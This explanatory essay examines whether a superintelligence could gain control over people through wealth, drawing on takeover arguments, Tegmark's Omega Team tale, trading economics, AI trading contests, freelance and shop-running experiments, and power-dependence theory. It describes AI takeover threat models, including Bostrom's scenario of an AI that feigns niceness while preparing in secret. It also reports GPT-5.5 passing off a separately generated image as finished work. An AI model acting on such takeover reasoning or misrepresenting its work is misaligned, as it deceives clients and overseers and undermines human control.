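# Could a Superintelligence Gain Control over People through Money, and Would Its Goals Matter?

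## The argument and where it came from

Some researchers fear that a very advanced AI could come to rule people without weapons, by earning or taking a great deal of money and using it to make people do what it wanted. This fear is part of a wider debate about AI takeover, in which an AI, or a small group of people, gains control that the rest of humanity cannot reverse. Most authors in that debate treat money as one of several tools, along with hacking, persuasion and new technology. Money is the most ordinary of these. An AI that makes money by selling things people want need not break any law, and many people would welcome it.

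The argument is about a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed the best humans in almost every kind of thinking, including business and strategy.

### Wealth, leverage and control

The word "power" causes much of the confusion here. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales uses it to mean, roughly, whatever helps many different agents reach many different ends. Money fits that description well, and so do information, allies and machines. Philosophers call this "power-to" and distinguish it from "power-over", which one person has over another to the extent that she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do.

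Bales uses the distinction to show that humans need not lose power when AI systems gain it. The argument that they must is that whenever one party gains power, another loses it, and AI systems will gain power, so humans will lose it. This is invalid because "power" means power-over in the first premise and power-to in the second. Nobody can have power over people unless some people are under it, but one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and her patients get well, and all of them can do more than before. Similarly, an AI with a trillion dollars would have an enormous amount of power-to, but that would not settle whether it controlled anybody.

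Economic leverage, which lies between the two, is the ability to change what others do by offering or withholding something they need. An employer has some leverage over its staff, and a company that sells the only supply of a vital drug has a great deal over the patients who need it. Control over people is stronger. It is the ability to decide what people do on matters that count, when they could not realistically refuse. Whether leverage amounts to control therefore depends largely on what happens to people who say no. A worker with three other job offers can leave a bad employer, but could not realistically do so if that employer were their only source of food.

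A billionaire's wealth gives her limited control over other people. She can hire thousands of them, buy a newspaper and pay for a candidate's campaign. But her staff can resign, her readers can cancel their subscriptions, and voters can watch her advertisements and still vote for someone else. She cannot tax anyone or lock anyone up, and a court can freeze her accounts.

People live under domination when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, whether or not that person ever uses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of this idea. The usual example is a slave who has a kind master and may go years without receiving a harsh order, but is still a slave. Not all power over people is domination. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the team's consent and for the players' good.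 Bales is worried about illegitimate power, and one plausible mark of it is that the holder can ignore the interests of those under it. On this view, a very rich and capable AI could dominate people without ever giving an order.

### Five claims

Getting from a rich AI to a ruling AI takes five claims.

1. The AI can get large sums of money.
2. It can keep the money and spend it.
3. Money on that scale buys control over people.
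4. Law and states fail to stop it.
5. The AI has a reason to do it.

Each of these can fail separately. Rivals with similar AIs might compete the profits away. The AI might earn a fortune and then lose it when a bank freezes its accounts. It might spend freely, only for people to take the money and carry on much as before. A government might notice and shut the operation down. Or the AI might be able to do all of this but have no reason to.

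The argument needs all five claims to hold, so its probability is the product of each claim's probability given the earlier ones. If each of these were 80%, for illustration, the product would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So a person can find every claim likely and still think that they probably won't all hold.

Anyone who estimates the five chances as if they were unrelated will get too low an overall probability, because the same ability could help with several steps. An AI with superhuman persuasion skills, for example, would be better at selling products, reassuring its bank and handling officials. The calculation also covers only control gained through money, and an AI that failed to get control that way might still get it by hacking or by force.

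The first four claims concern what an AI could do, while the fifth, that it has a reason to do it, depends on its goals. Bales breaks this fifth claim into four more: that some AI systems will pursue goals, that some of those goals will be long-term and large-scale, that humans will lack the control needed to keep the goals compatible with human flourishing, and that the goals will give the systems a reason to seek power. He thinks the existing arguments for the strong assumptions behind a radical takeover are speculative, and he considers the question unsettled.

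It helps to sort the possible goals into three kinds:

- Benign goals include the welfare of people, though one always has to ask which people, and whether their consent counts.
- Indifferent goals count people neither for nor against, as with an AI that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi.
- Malign goals include harming people or ruling them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, intelligence alone does not determine which kind of goal an AI has. An AI that simply obeys its owner needs no goal of its own in this sense, since the owner can supply the reason for what it does.

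### From a chess robot to the financial markets

The claim about motive has the longest written history of the five. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper he posted in late 2007 and published in 2008 in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show "drives", including one to acquire resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

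Omohundro presented the idea at the conference in March 2008 with a deliberately harmless example, a robot built to play chess. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition covers any goal and any internal design. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, energy and matter, and a goal that concerns only chess gives the robot no reason to avoid hurting people to get them. He concludes that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

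The later text *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) makes money an explicit part of the example. The robot could spend extra money on chess books and tutors, so it develops a subgoal of getting money, which gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to hurry, because resources it gets early are useful to it for longer and are no longer available to anyone else.

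The argument so far is almost entirely about why an AI would want money. Omohundro does not explain how the robot would succeed in robbing a bank, or what would happen when the police came. Books and tutors would not give it control over anyone. Bostrom broadened the reasoning in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence", which has its critics. He observed that people accumulate wealth largely for social reasons, including status and influence. He argued that an AI outside human society would still not be content with little, because with mature technology extra matter and energy could serve almost any goal.

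Financial markets entered the public debate about AI in May 2014, when The Independent published an article on whether people were taking AI seriously enough, by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote that one could imagine AI "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders" and developing weapons beyond human understanding, but they did not explain how it would do so. They also drew a distinction that has lasted, between the short-term impact of AI, which depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact, which depends on whether it can be controlled at all.

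Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed that summer and gave money a specific role in an AI takeover. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. Economic productivity would earn the AI money to spend on the takeover. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that merely outperformed every existing company would not qualify. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, then acts in the open, perhaps killing the humans at the outset. The scenario does not end with an AI that governs people by paying them.

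The same page includes early objections, including one from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence's relation to humans with a human's relation to mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to mice, since an elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but does not control mice. If Davis is right, a superintelligence might not even be able to earn large sums.

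One reader worried about a trading AI that gathered trillions of dollars and so gave great power to those who controlled it. Another accepted that an AI could make the money, but replied that the world would close the stock markets permanently before it tolerated such dominance by a single trader, and that anyone wanting shares would have to appear in person and sign on paper. This is a fair objection about stock markets, which governments can close, but it is weaker against an AI that earns its money from many ordinary businesses. A commenter on another copy of the discussion suggested that a well-funded AI might need only human-level skill at persuasion to get researchers to help it improve.

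### The Omega Team

The fullest account of the whole route is fictional. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with the tale of the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company. The excerpt in Nautilus, *The Last Invention of Man*, includes the sums of money involved.

The team has built an AI called Prometheus, whose great strength is programming other AI systems. They start it on a Friday morning and let it redesign itself. By nightfall it is good enough to earn money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks such as transcribing audio. Prometheus writes small programs that do the tasks, and the team runs them on rented Amazon computers under thousands of invented names. Every dollar of rent brings in more than two dollars of pay. Customers typically pay after about eight hours and the team reinvests at once, so its money doubles three times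 a day. This growth soon stops because the number of tasks is limited and the team would attract attention if it earned more than roughly $1 million a day.

The Omegas weigh safety as much as profit in choosing what to sell next. They decide against the stock market, partly because new rules on derivatives have limited their options and partly because their own products would pay far better. Computer games look excellent, since they think $1 million of computing could produce a game worth $250 million in its first week. But a game has to run on customers' machines, and their security specialist warns that Prometheus could use it to escape. They settle on films and series, which people only watch. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month of the site's launch and more than $100 million a day after three months, or about $36 billion a year. Shell companies and fake film suppliers in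 remote towns hide the source.

At this point the Omegas are extremely rich but control hardly anyone except their own employees. Over the next few years they add technology firms, which they secretly own through intermediaries and whose inventions competitors cannot match. Robots from these firms gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, farming and several other industries. The firms then spend much of their profit hiring people, often the workers who lost their jobs, for community projects, and give generously to local politicians.

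The Omegas gain political influence through news channels. Within a year of the first launch they open free channels, designed to lose money, and spend more on journalism than anyone ever has. At first the channels mainly earn trust. About two years after the launch of Prometheus, they begin to persuade. Support grows for a programme of seven slogans, including democracy, tax cuts, free trade and cuts to military spending, and most of the seven weaken national governments. Parties that adopt the programme win by landslides, with candidates Prometheus has picked. Winning over the poor costs little, because the poorest half of humanity had been earning only about 4% of the world's income. A charity called the Humanitarian Alliance, funded by the Omega companies, eventually has a larger budget than all governments combined and works as a world government.

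Tegmark's tale is not evidence that any of these steps would succeed, but it shows how many conditions the plan depends on. Besides money, the Omegas need persuasive media, unmatched inventions and well-placed bribes, and coups and uprisings remove the few dictators who refuse to be bought. Nobody else has a comparable AI, and states put up little resistance. The Omegas satisfy censors where they must, and no tax office or competition authority ever works out who is behind their shell companies.

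At the end the Omegas, not Prometheus, rule the planet. They treat Prometheus as an oracle and have kept it confined from the start because they could not be sure how its goals would change as it improved itself. The Omegas are a chief executive and his handpicked staff, and they take over the world because they are convinced that someone less idealistic would otherwise do it first. The excerpt ends before Tegmark reveals what they plan to do with the planet.

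## How much money an AI could make

An AI could make money by trading in financial markets, selling its work, founding firms and inventing products, or committing theft and fraud. Intelligence helps with all four, but other things limit how much it can make.

| Source of money | What intelligence adds | What else limits income |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Better forecasts of prices | Starting capital, the size of the market, and finding people to trade with |
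| Selling work | Good work in many fields, done quickly and cheaply | The number of customers, and competition from AIs that customers can rent themselves |
| Firms and inventions | Better products and better management | Capital, factories, testing and time |
| Theft and fraud | Finding weak points and deceiving people | Detection, frozen accounts and the trouble of spending stolen money |

### Trading and the size of the market

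A trader needs an account, some capital and better forecasts than other people's, but no factory or staff. At first, a lack of capital limits her profits. If she starts with $10,000 and makes 1% a day, reinvesting everything, she has about $120,000 after a year of 250 trading days. At that rate she would pass $100 million in the fourth year.

By then she has a different problem, because her own orders move the price. A large buyer takes the cheapest shares first and then has to pay more to persuade other holders to sell, and other traders may notice the buying and raise their prices. This effect, called market impact, grows roughly with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far.

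A rough estimate of the profit on an order of Q dollars needs only a few more numbers. The edge, e, is how far the trader correctly expects the price to rise. The volatility, σ, is how far the price typically moves in a day, and V is the value of the shares that change hands in a day. The order itself pushes the price up by about Yσ√(Q/V), where Y is a constant near 1, and this comes out of the edge:

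profit ≈ Q(e − Yσ√(Q/V))

Suppose the edge e is 1%, the volatility σ is 2%, people trade V = $1 billion of the stock a day, and Y is 1. An order of $10 million moves the price by 0.2% and earns about $80,000. An order of $250 million moves it by 1% and earns nothing. The most profitable order is (4/9)V(e/Yσ)², or about $111 million. It moves the price by two-thirds of the edge and earns about $370,000.

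The profit on the best order grows with the cube of the trader's edge. Doubling her edge through better forecasting therefore raises her profit eightfold, to about $3 million. If competitors with similar AIs instead halve her original edge, her profit drops to about $46,000.

The example is only illustrative. *Anomalous Price Impact and the Critical Nature of Liquidity in Financial Markets* (Tóth et al., 2011) found the square-root pattern in nearly 500,000 futures orders placed by a Paris hedge fund. *Does the Square-Root Price Impact Law Hold Universally?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2025) found it in eight years of data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. For American shares, *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact* (Almgren et al., 2005) estimated a power closer to 0.6 than to the square root's 0.5. Most of the evidence comes from orders of at most a few per cent of a day's trading. The $111 million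 order is 11% of a day's trading, and doubling the edge would raise that to 44%, far outside the range where the formula should be trusted. The formula also assumes that the whole order trades at the final price. A trader who buys gradually pays about two-thirds of the final impact on average, which would raise the most profitable order to $250 million and the profit to about $830,000.

Even with these caveats, the formula is useful for a rough estimate. An AI that found a new 1% edge in 100 such stocks every trading day would make about $9 billion a year. That would take extraordinary forecasting, yet Jane Street, a private trading firm, took in roughly $20 billion from trading in 2024, with much smaller edges in many more markets.

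The Medallion fund is the best-known real example of a capacity limit. It belongs to Renaissance Technologies, an American firm built by mathematicians and computer scientists. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the fund returned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. A million dollars growing at that rate for 31 years would become more than $6 trillion. The fund's trading profits over those years were a little over $100 billion, because Renaissance kept it small. It stopped taking new money from outsiders in 1993, later returned outsiders' remaining money, and has paid out profits to keep the fund at around $10 billion. Its managers evidently thought they couldn't invest much more at a similar return.

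### Finding someone to trade with

An AI that knows exactly what a share is worth can't profit from that knowledge if nobody will trade with it. Suppose a share is worth either $90 or $110, and everyone knows that the AI can tell which. If the AI offers to buy at $100, the share must be worth $110, so the owner should keep it. If the AI offers to sell at $100, the share must be worth $90, so nobody should buy it.

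The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this, the no-trade theorem, in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). They assumed that traders are rational, would agree about the probabilities if they had the same information, and have already made every trade they want for other reasons, such as spreading risk. If some of them then learn something privately, and it is common knowledge that both sides are willing to trade, nobody can expect to gain by trading, because each side can work out what the other's willingness reveals.

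Real markets do not meet these conditions. People sell shares to pay for a house, airlines buy oil contracts to protect themselves against price rises, and plenty of traders are overconfident. So a superior trader can still make money, but the theorem implies that her profits have to come from people who have some other reason to trade, or who don't realise whom they are dealing with. Such trading is limited, and there would be less of it if everyone knew that a superintelligence was in the market.

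*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that prices cannot reflect everything anyone could find out, because then nobody would pay to find it out. Prices must stay wrong enough to reward the people who do the research. In the paper's model, as more traders become informed, prices reveal more to everyone else, and each trader gains less by being informed. If an AI could do research far more cheaply than people, it could make good money for a while, but its trading would correct the pricing errors it profits from.

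One reply is that markets are largely anonymous. Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) models a trader with secret information who buys gradually and hides among people trading for other reasons. Her profit is proportional to the amount of that other trading. An AI could do the same, but market makers, the firms that quote prices for buying and selling all day, would notice that they kept losing to somebody, even without knowing who it was. They would widen the gap between their two prices, which would make trading more expensive for everyone and drive away some of the people the AI had been profiting from.

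A better reply is that an AI can sell something useful instead. People have a reason to refuse to sell their shares if they learn that a very clever trader wants them, but a chemist's cleverness gives patients a reason to buy the medicine she designed. The economics therefore supports the decision of Tegmark's fictional Omega Team to choose products over the stock market.

### What AI traders earn now

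The AI agents in public trading tests have not reached either limit, because most of them lose money. The best-known tests are the Alpha Arena contests, run by the American start-up Nof1. In the first season, in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures for 17 days. According to *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, all six got the same instructions and market data but no news, they could take positions of up to 20 times their stake, and no human could intervene.

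Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 ended with between $4,126 and $5,799. Sina gives different figures for these four, but in both accounts each lost more than 30%. Qwen made only 43 trades, and with that much leverage, a few lucky bets in 17 days could easily produce a 22% gain.

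The next season, 1.5, is more informative because each model competed in four parallel contests, with different instructions and $10,000 for each. For two weeks in late 2025, eight models traded tokens that track American technology stocks. According to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), they lost about a third of the money overall, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Qwen, which had won the first season by trading rarely, made 1,418 trades in one of the contests.

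Grok 4.20 won, with an average gain of 12%. It made money in all four contests, according to the organiser's statement in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. The other seven models had two profitable results between them. If the six profits had fallen at random among the 32 accounts, the chance that some model would make money in all four contests would be about 1 in 300. That would suggest skill if the four accounts were independent. But the same model trading the same few stocks in the same two weeks will tend to make the same bets, so Grok may have been lucky only once or twice.

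Results like these are hard to repeat. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for trading strategies that AI models design, reports that models can trade very differently from one run to the next, even on settings meant to remove randomness, which makes a single live contest statistically unreliable.

Larger tests in 2026 had similar results, and bad luck is a much less plausible explanation for thousands of agents than for six. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two groups of agents. The first group, in February and March, had 3,505 agents that all used the same Qwen model. They traded real cryptocurrency with users' money for 21 days, in a market of 12 "memecoins", tokens with little behind them except popularity. The second group, from June to August, consisted of agents that users had designed themselves. They traded cryptocurrency futures, mostly in simulated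 accounts of $10,000. Neither group showed any ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall. The second group lost money and did worse than a benchmark of ordinary retail traders.

AI agents have done no better at trading options, which are contracts whose value depends on an asset's future price. In *LiveOption* (2026), typical returns were negative in every task. An even later benchmark, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), concluded that the agents' returns came from the whole market rising (beta), not from their own judgement (alpha).

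Some traders doubt that the public contests measure what AI can do. ThinkAdvisor quotes Jim Moran, whose blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them. The median model made money in only two, but Moran thinks the contests are too short and noisy for firm conclusions, and that the same agents would do better inside a good hedge fund, with its private research and faster trading. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says that models need elaborate software and data around them to have a chance, so any profit would partly belong to the people who built them. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no trading bot with a lasting edge, but he expects that whoever first builds one will keep quiet about it. He seems right to me about the incentives, so failure in public contests is only weak evidence about private trading bots.

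### Selling work

Workers earn a little over half of the world's output, or more than $50 trillion a year. An AI that could do most of their work would in principle have an enormous market, and its customers would be glad to deal with it.

The best test of how much paid work AI agents can do now is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built with Scale Labs. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, worth $143,991 in total, in fields such as architecture, video, audio, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and it succeeds if human evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

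When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. Fable 5 is the latest model with a published score, and later models may well do better.

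The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is too large to be luck. With 240 projects, chance could shift the higher score by only four or five points either way. But some of the improvement comes from larger budgets and better equipment, which people provided, though they didn't help with the projects themselves. At the launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. The newer tests allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out.

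Whether Fable 5 could make a living this way depends on its costs. The average project paid $633. If clients paid only for acceptable work, and Fable 5 did equally well on cheap and expensive projects, it would earn about $100 per attempt before costs. It would lose money if it usually spent its full $150, and make money if it spent less than $100 or chose only the projects it was good at. It would also need to satisfy clients honestly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. The Center for AI Safety tried out an automated judge, which accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as the human evaluators did.

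The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do. It has no projects that involve talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks like these are so self-contained that even a high score would not mean an AI could do the whole job.

A more capable AI would face a different limit, because its customers can rent an AI too. Upwork, the website where the freelancers in the index found their work, acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported this in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). In the same quarter, the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% from a year earlier, but the average pay per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found larger budgets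 and more hours for AI-related projects. Both findings may be right, since simple jobs can get cheaper while complicated ones grow. If many AIs can do a job equally well, its price will fall towards the cost of the computing, and an AI can earn much more than that only by doing work the others can't.

### Running firms and inventing products

A firm can earn far more than a freelancer, but somebody has to manage stock, prices, suppliers and customers. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether an AI could do this on a very small scale. *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat. People from Andon Labs, an AI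 safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and played the wholesaler. Claudius's instructions were to make a profit and not let the balance fall below zero.

Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods, but it ran the business badly and lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would bear the offer in mind. It bought tungsten cubes, which an employee had requested as a joke, and sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into giving them discounts and free goods. When someone pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic's staff suspected that training Claude to be helpful had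 made it too willing to agree to requests.

The second phase went better. Anthropic's December report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes how newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, ran the business with better tools for tracking customers, costs and stock. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, meant to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

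The models clearly became more skilled, but their tools also improved, and the customers had begun to tire of haggling. People still delivered the goods, filled the shelves and checked every purchase. They also corrected the agents' mistakes. For example, Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing a future price for onions until an employee told them that American law bans onion futures. Sales were also small, with Cash reporting $2,649 in one message against a quarterly target of $15,000. Anthropic has since tried a marketplace, described in the blog post *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026), and Andon Labs tests newer models in Vending-Bench, a simulated version of the shop.

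A superintelligence would presumably focus on designing medicines, machines or software that nobody else could, which could earn much more than selling goods such as tungsten cubes. Capital would be less of a constraint after the first success, because investors would compete to supply it. Physical production and testing would still take time. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years has to run for five years. Software and entertainment avoid most of these delays.

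Inventors keep little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured only about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations or forced prices down, so consumers got most of the gain. Even a 2.2% share could earn a superintelligence a fortune. If its inventions raised world output by a tenth, that share of the gain would be around $240 billion a year. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, made about $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest annual profits any company has reported. The AI might keep much more than 2.2% if nobody could copy its inventions, or less if it had equally capable rivals.

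### Theft and fraud

Theft needs no customers and little capital, and a superintelligence could be very good at finding weaknesses in software and at deceiving people. Even human criminals can steal large sums. In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit.

Stealing money is easier than keeping it. In 2016 thieves tried to move nearly $1 billion out of the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Banks stopped most of the transfers, and the thieves got away with about $81 million. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes, but a bigger theft gives more people a reason to look for the money, and victims improve their defences afterwards. Large thefts are therefore hard to repeat year after year.

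Theft could still matter a great deal as a source of starting capital. An AI with $10,000 would need years of excellent trading to reach $100 million, but a single successful theft could get it there in a day. It could then move into legitimate business, where it could make larger sums. However, authorities could still seize any firm it built with the stolen money if investigators traced the money to its source.

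## How money turns into control over people

An AI that had made a fortune could pay people for single tasks, employ them, become the supplier of something they need, buy the firms, debts and media around them, or pay the officials who govern them.

### Power and dependence

Control depends on what people lose by saying no, and the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, turned this into a rule. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

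P(A over B) = D(B on A)

He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B depends more on A the more she wants what A can provide, and less the easier it is to get elsewhere. The difficulty of going elsewhere also matters, so an employee depends less on her employer if she could take another job without a long commute.

Emerson left open exactly how these factors combine, which he thought was a matter for observation. In a purely economic relationship it is easy to work out a rough figure. If the relationship is worth v to B, her best alternative is worth u, and switching would cost her c, she will put up with demands that cost her up to

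v − u + c

Suppose a job pays $1,000 a week, a similar job nearby pays $970, and the worker would give up $20 a week to avoid the trouble of changing jobs. Her employer can make demands that cost her up to $50 a week, such as a little unpaid overtime, before she leaves. If there is no other job and she would have to live on benefits of $300 a week, the limit rises to $700. The worse her best alternative is, the more her employer can demand. So an employer paying a normal wage in a competitive labour market has little control over its workers, however rich it is, while the only supplier of something essential has a great deal of control over the people who need it.

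Emerson treated power as a property of a relationship rather than of a person. He thought it was empty to say that somebody has power without saying over whom, and he left wealth out of his general theory because it matters only in some relationships. A trillion dollars would give an AI some power over people who want money and can't easily earn it elsewhere, but very little over people who already have enough.

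Dependence is usually mutual. If an AI needed people to run its power stations, those people would have power over it. Emerson lists four changes that make an unequal relationship more equal. The weaker side can want less, or find another source of what it wants. The stronger side can come to value the relationship more, for example because it brings status. Or it can lose its own alternatives, as when workers form a union and the employer can no longer bargain with them one at a time.

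People can also adapt to an unequal relationship without making it more equal. The weaker side can change its values until obeying hurts less, which Emerson calls cost reduction. People who had come to like an AI's rules would still depend on it as much as before, so their contentment would be poor evidence that they were free.

### Paying for single tasks

An AI that pays someone to do one task gets only that task. The worker can refuse by ignoring the offer, and she owes the AI nothing once the task is done.

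RentAHuman attracted publicity in 2026 as a website where AI agents could hire people. An agent can search for workers by skill, location and price, book one, and release the payment from escrow when she finishes. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted 303 active listings on 20 February. The site's home page gave a total of 12,049, but this was probably the number of openings in all listings ever posted, since one listing can hire many people. The site also claimed 539,000 registered workers, or about 1,800 for every active listing.

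Clients can ask for a lot because so many workers compete for so few tasks. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from 31 May. Nearly half (48.5%) asked for action in the physical world, 37.1% wanted a photo as proof, and 30.9% wanted proof of identity. A worker who finds this intrusive can decline and lose only a small fee, though that loss matters more if she lives on such fees.

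Neither study shows AI agents directing large numbers of people. Both looked at listings, not at what workers did afterward. Many of the clients may also be human, because the site's data label only some of them as agents or bots.

Single tasks could still add up to a way for an AI to act in the physical world, which is power-to in Bales's sense. An AI could pay one person to rent a warehouse, another to receive parcels and a third to connect some equipment, without telling any of them the purpose. It would not control these people, since they could all refuse the next task, but they might not know that they had a reason to refuse.

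### Employing people

An employer buys a person's time and the right to tell her what to do within the limits of her job. Emerson illustrates these limits with a university dean, who can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the other lecturers also expect it. They would take the lecturer's side if the dean ordered him to polish the dean's car.

A rich AI could extend these limits by paying above the market rate. If it offered $1,500 a week for work that pays $970 elsewhere, leaving would cost the worker $550 a week, counting the trouble of changing jobs. She would put up with far more than she would from a normal employer, though probably not a serious risk of prison. This obedience would be expensive, since paying a million people an extra $530 a week would cost about $28 billion a year.

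Andon Labs, which helped Anthropic with the office shop in Project Vend, put an AI in charge of human staff at a shop called Andon Market. The AI hired and later fired staff. Andon Labs was their legal employer, so it owed them their wages and was responsible for how the AI treated them. An AI can therefore make a manager's decisions about people's jobs when a company lends it the authority. The case does not show that an AI could be an employer without such a company, or that it could make staff do anything they would rather resign than do.

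### Making people dependent

To get more control than an ordinary employer has, an AI would have to make the consequences of refusal worse. In Pullman, near Chicago, for example, the railway-carriage company that built the town in the 1880s was both the main employer and the landlord. When business fell off in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter but did not lower rents. A worker who protested could lose both her job and her home. The workers went on strike in 1894 anyway, and federal troops helped defeat them. Four years later, the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the houses. The company could impose harsh terms, but it could not stop workers from acting together, and it did not control the courts.

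States can become dependent in the same way. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways trade makes a country more powerful. The supply effect is that imports such as oil and metals make the country stronger, particularly in war. The influence effect is that it can threaten to stop trading. This threat works if the other country would lose much more from the break or take much longer to adjust.

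Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's imports came from Germany and more than half of its exports went there, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade in either direction. Losing this trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany. Germany had gained this position without threats, by paying high prices for crops that were hard to sell elsewhere, often in a form of money that the sellers could spend only on German goods. Many Bulgarians profited from this trade and had good reason to want it to continue.

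An AI could become a sole supplier by selling excellent medicine or electricity so cheaply that its competitors closed. Its customers would be better off at first, and might see no danger until the alternatives were gone. But even extreme dependence doesn't give a supplier complete control. Bulgaria, which depended heavily on Germany, joined its side in 1941, when German troops were ready to enter the country, but never sent its army to fight the Soviet Union.

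Dependence also tends to shrink once a supplier takes advantage of it. During a dispute with Japan in 2010, China restricted its exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Japan invested in other suppliers and in ways of using less, and over the following decade China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. Finding another source is the second of Emerson's four changes, and here it took years. A supplier therefore has the most leverage when it sells something people need immediately and can't store or replace, such as electricity, and much less when they can stockpile what it sells.

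The AI would also have to keep others from copying its products. Copying keeps most inventors' profits low, and it would also let the AI's customers buy from someone else. A government might also take over a supplier's plants if it thought the supplier was using the country's dependence to force concessions.

### Buying firms, debt and media

Buying a firm makes many people dependent on the buyer at once. The new owner can choose the board, which can replace the managers, who give the staff their orders. But staff and customers are as free to leave as before, so an AI that bought one of ten supermarket chains would have little control over anybody's diet. If it bought all ten, people would have few other places to get food.

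Buying control of a firm costs less than buying all of it. A buyer with 51% of the voting shares can choose the board. If she owns 51% of a holding company that owns 51% of the firm, she controls the firm with about 26% of the capital, and adding a second holding company above the first lowers this to about 13%. An AI with $10 billion could in principle control firms worth $75 billion this way if other investors put up the rest, though they would be less willing to do so if they knew an AI controlled their money.

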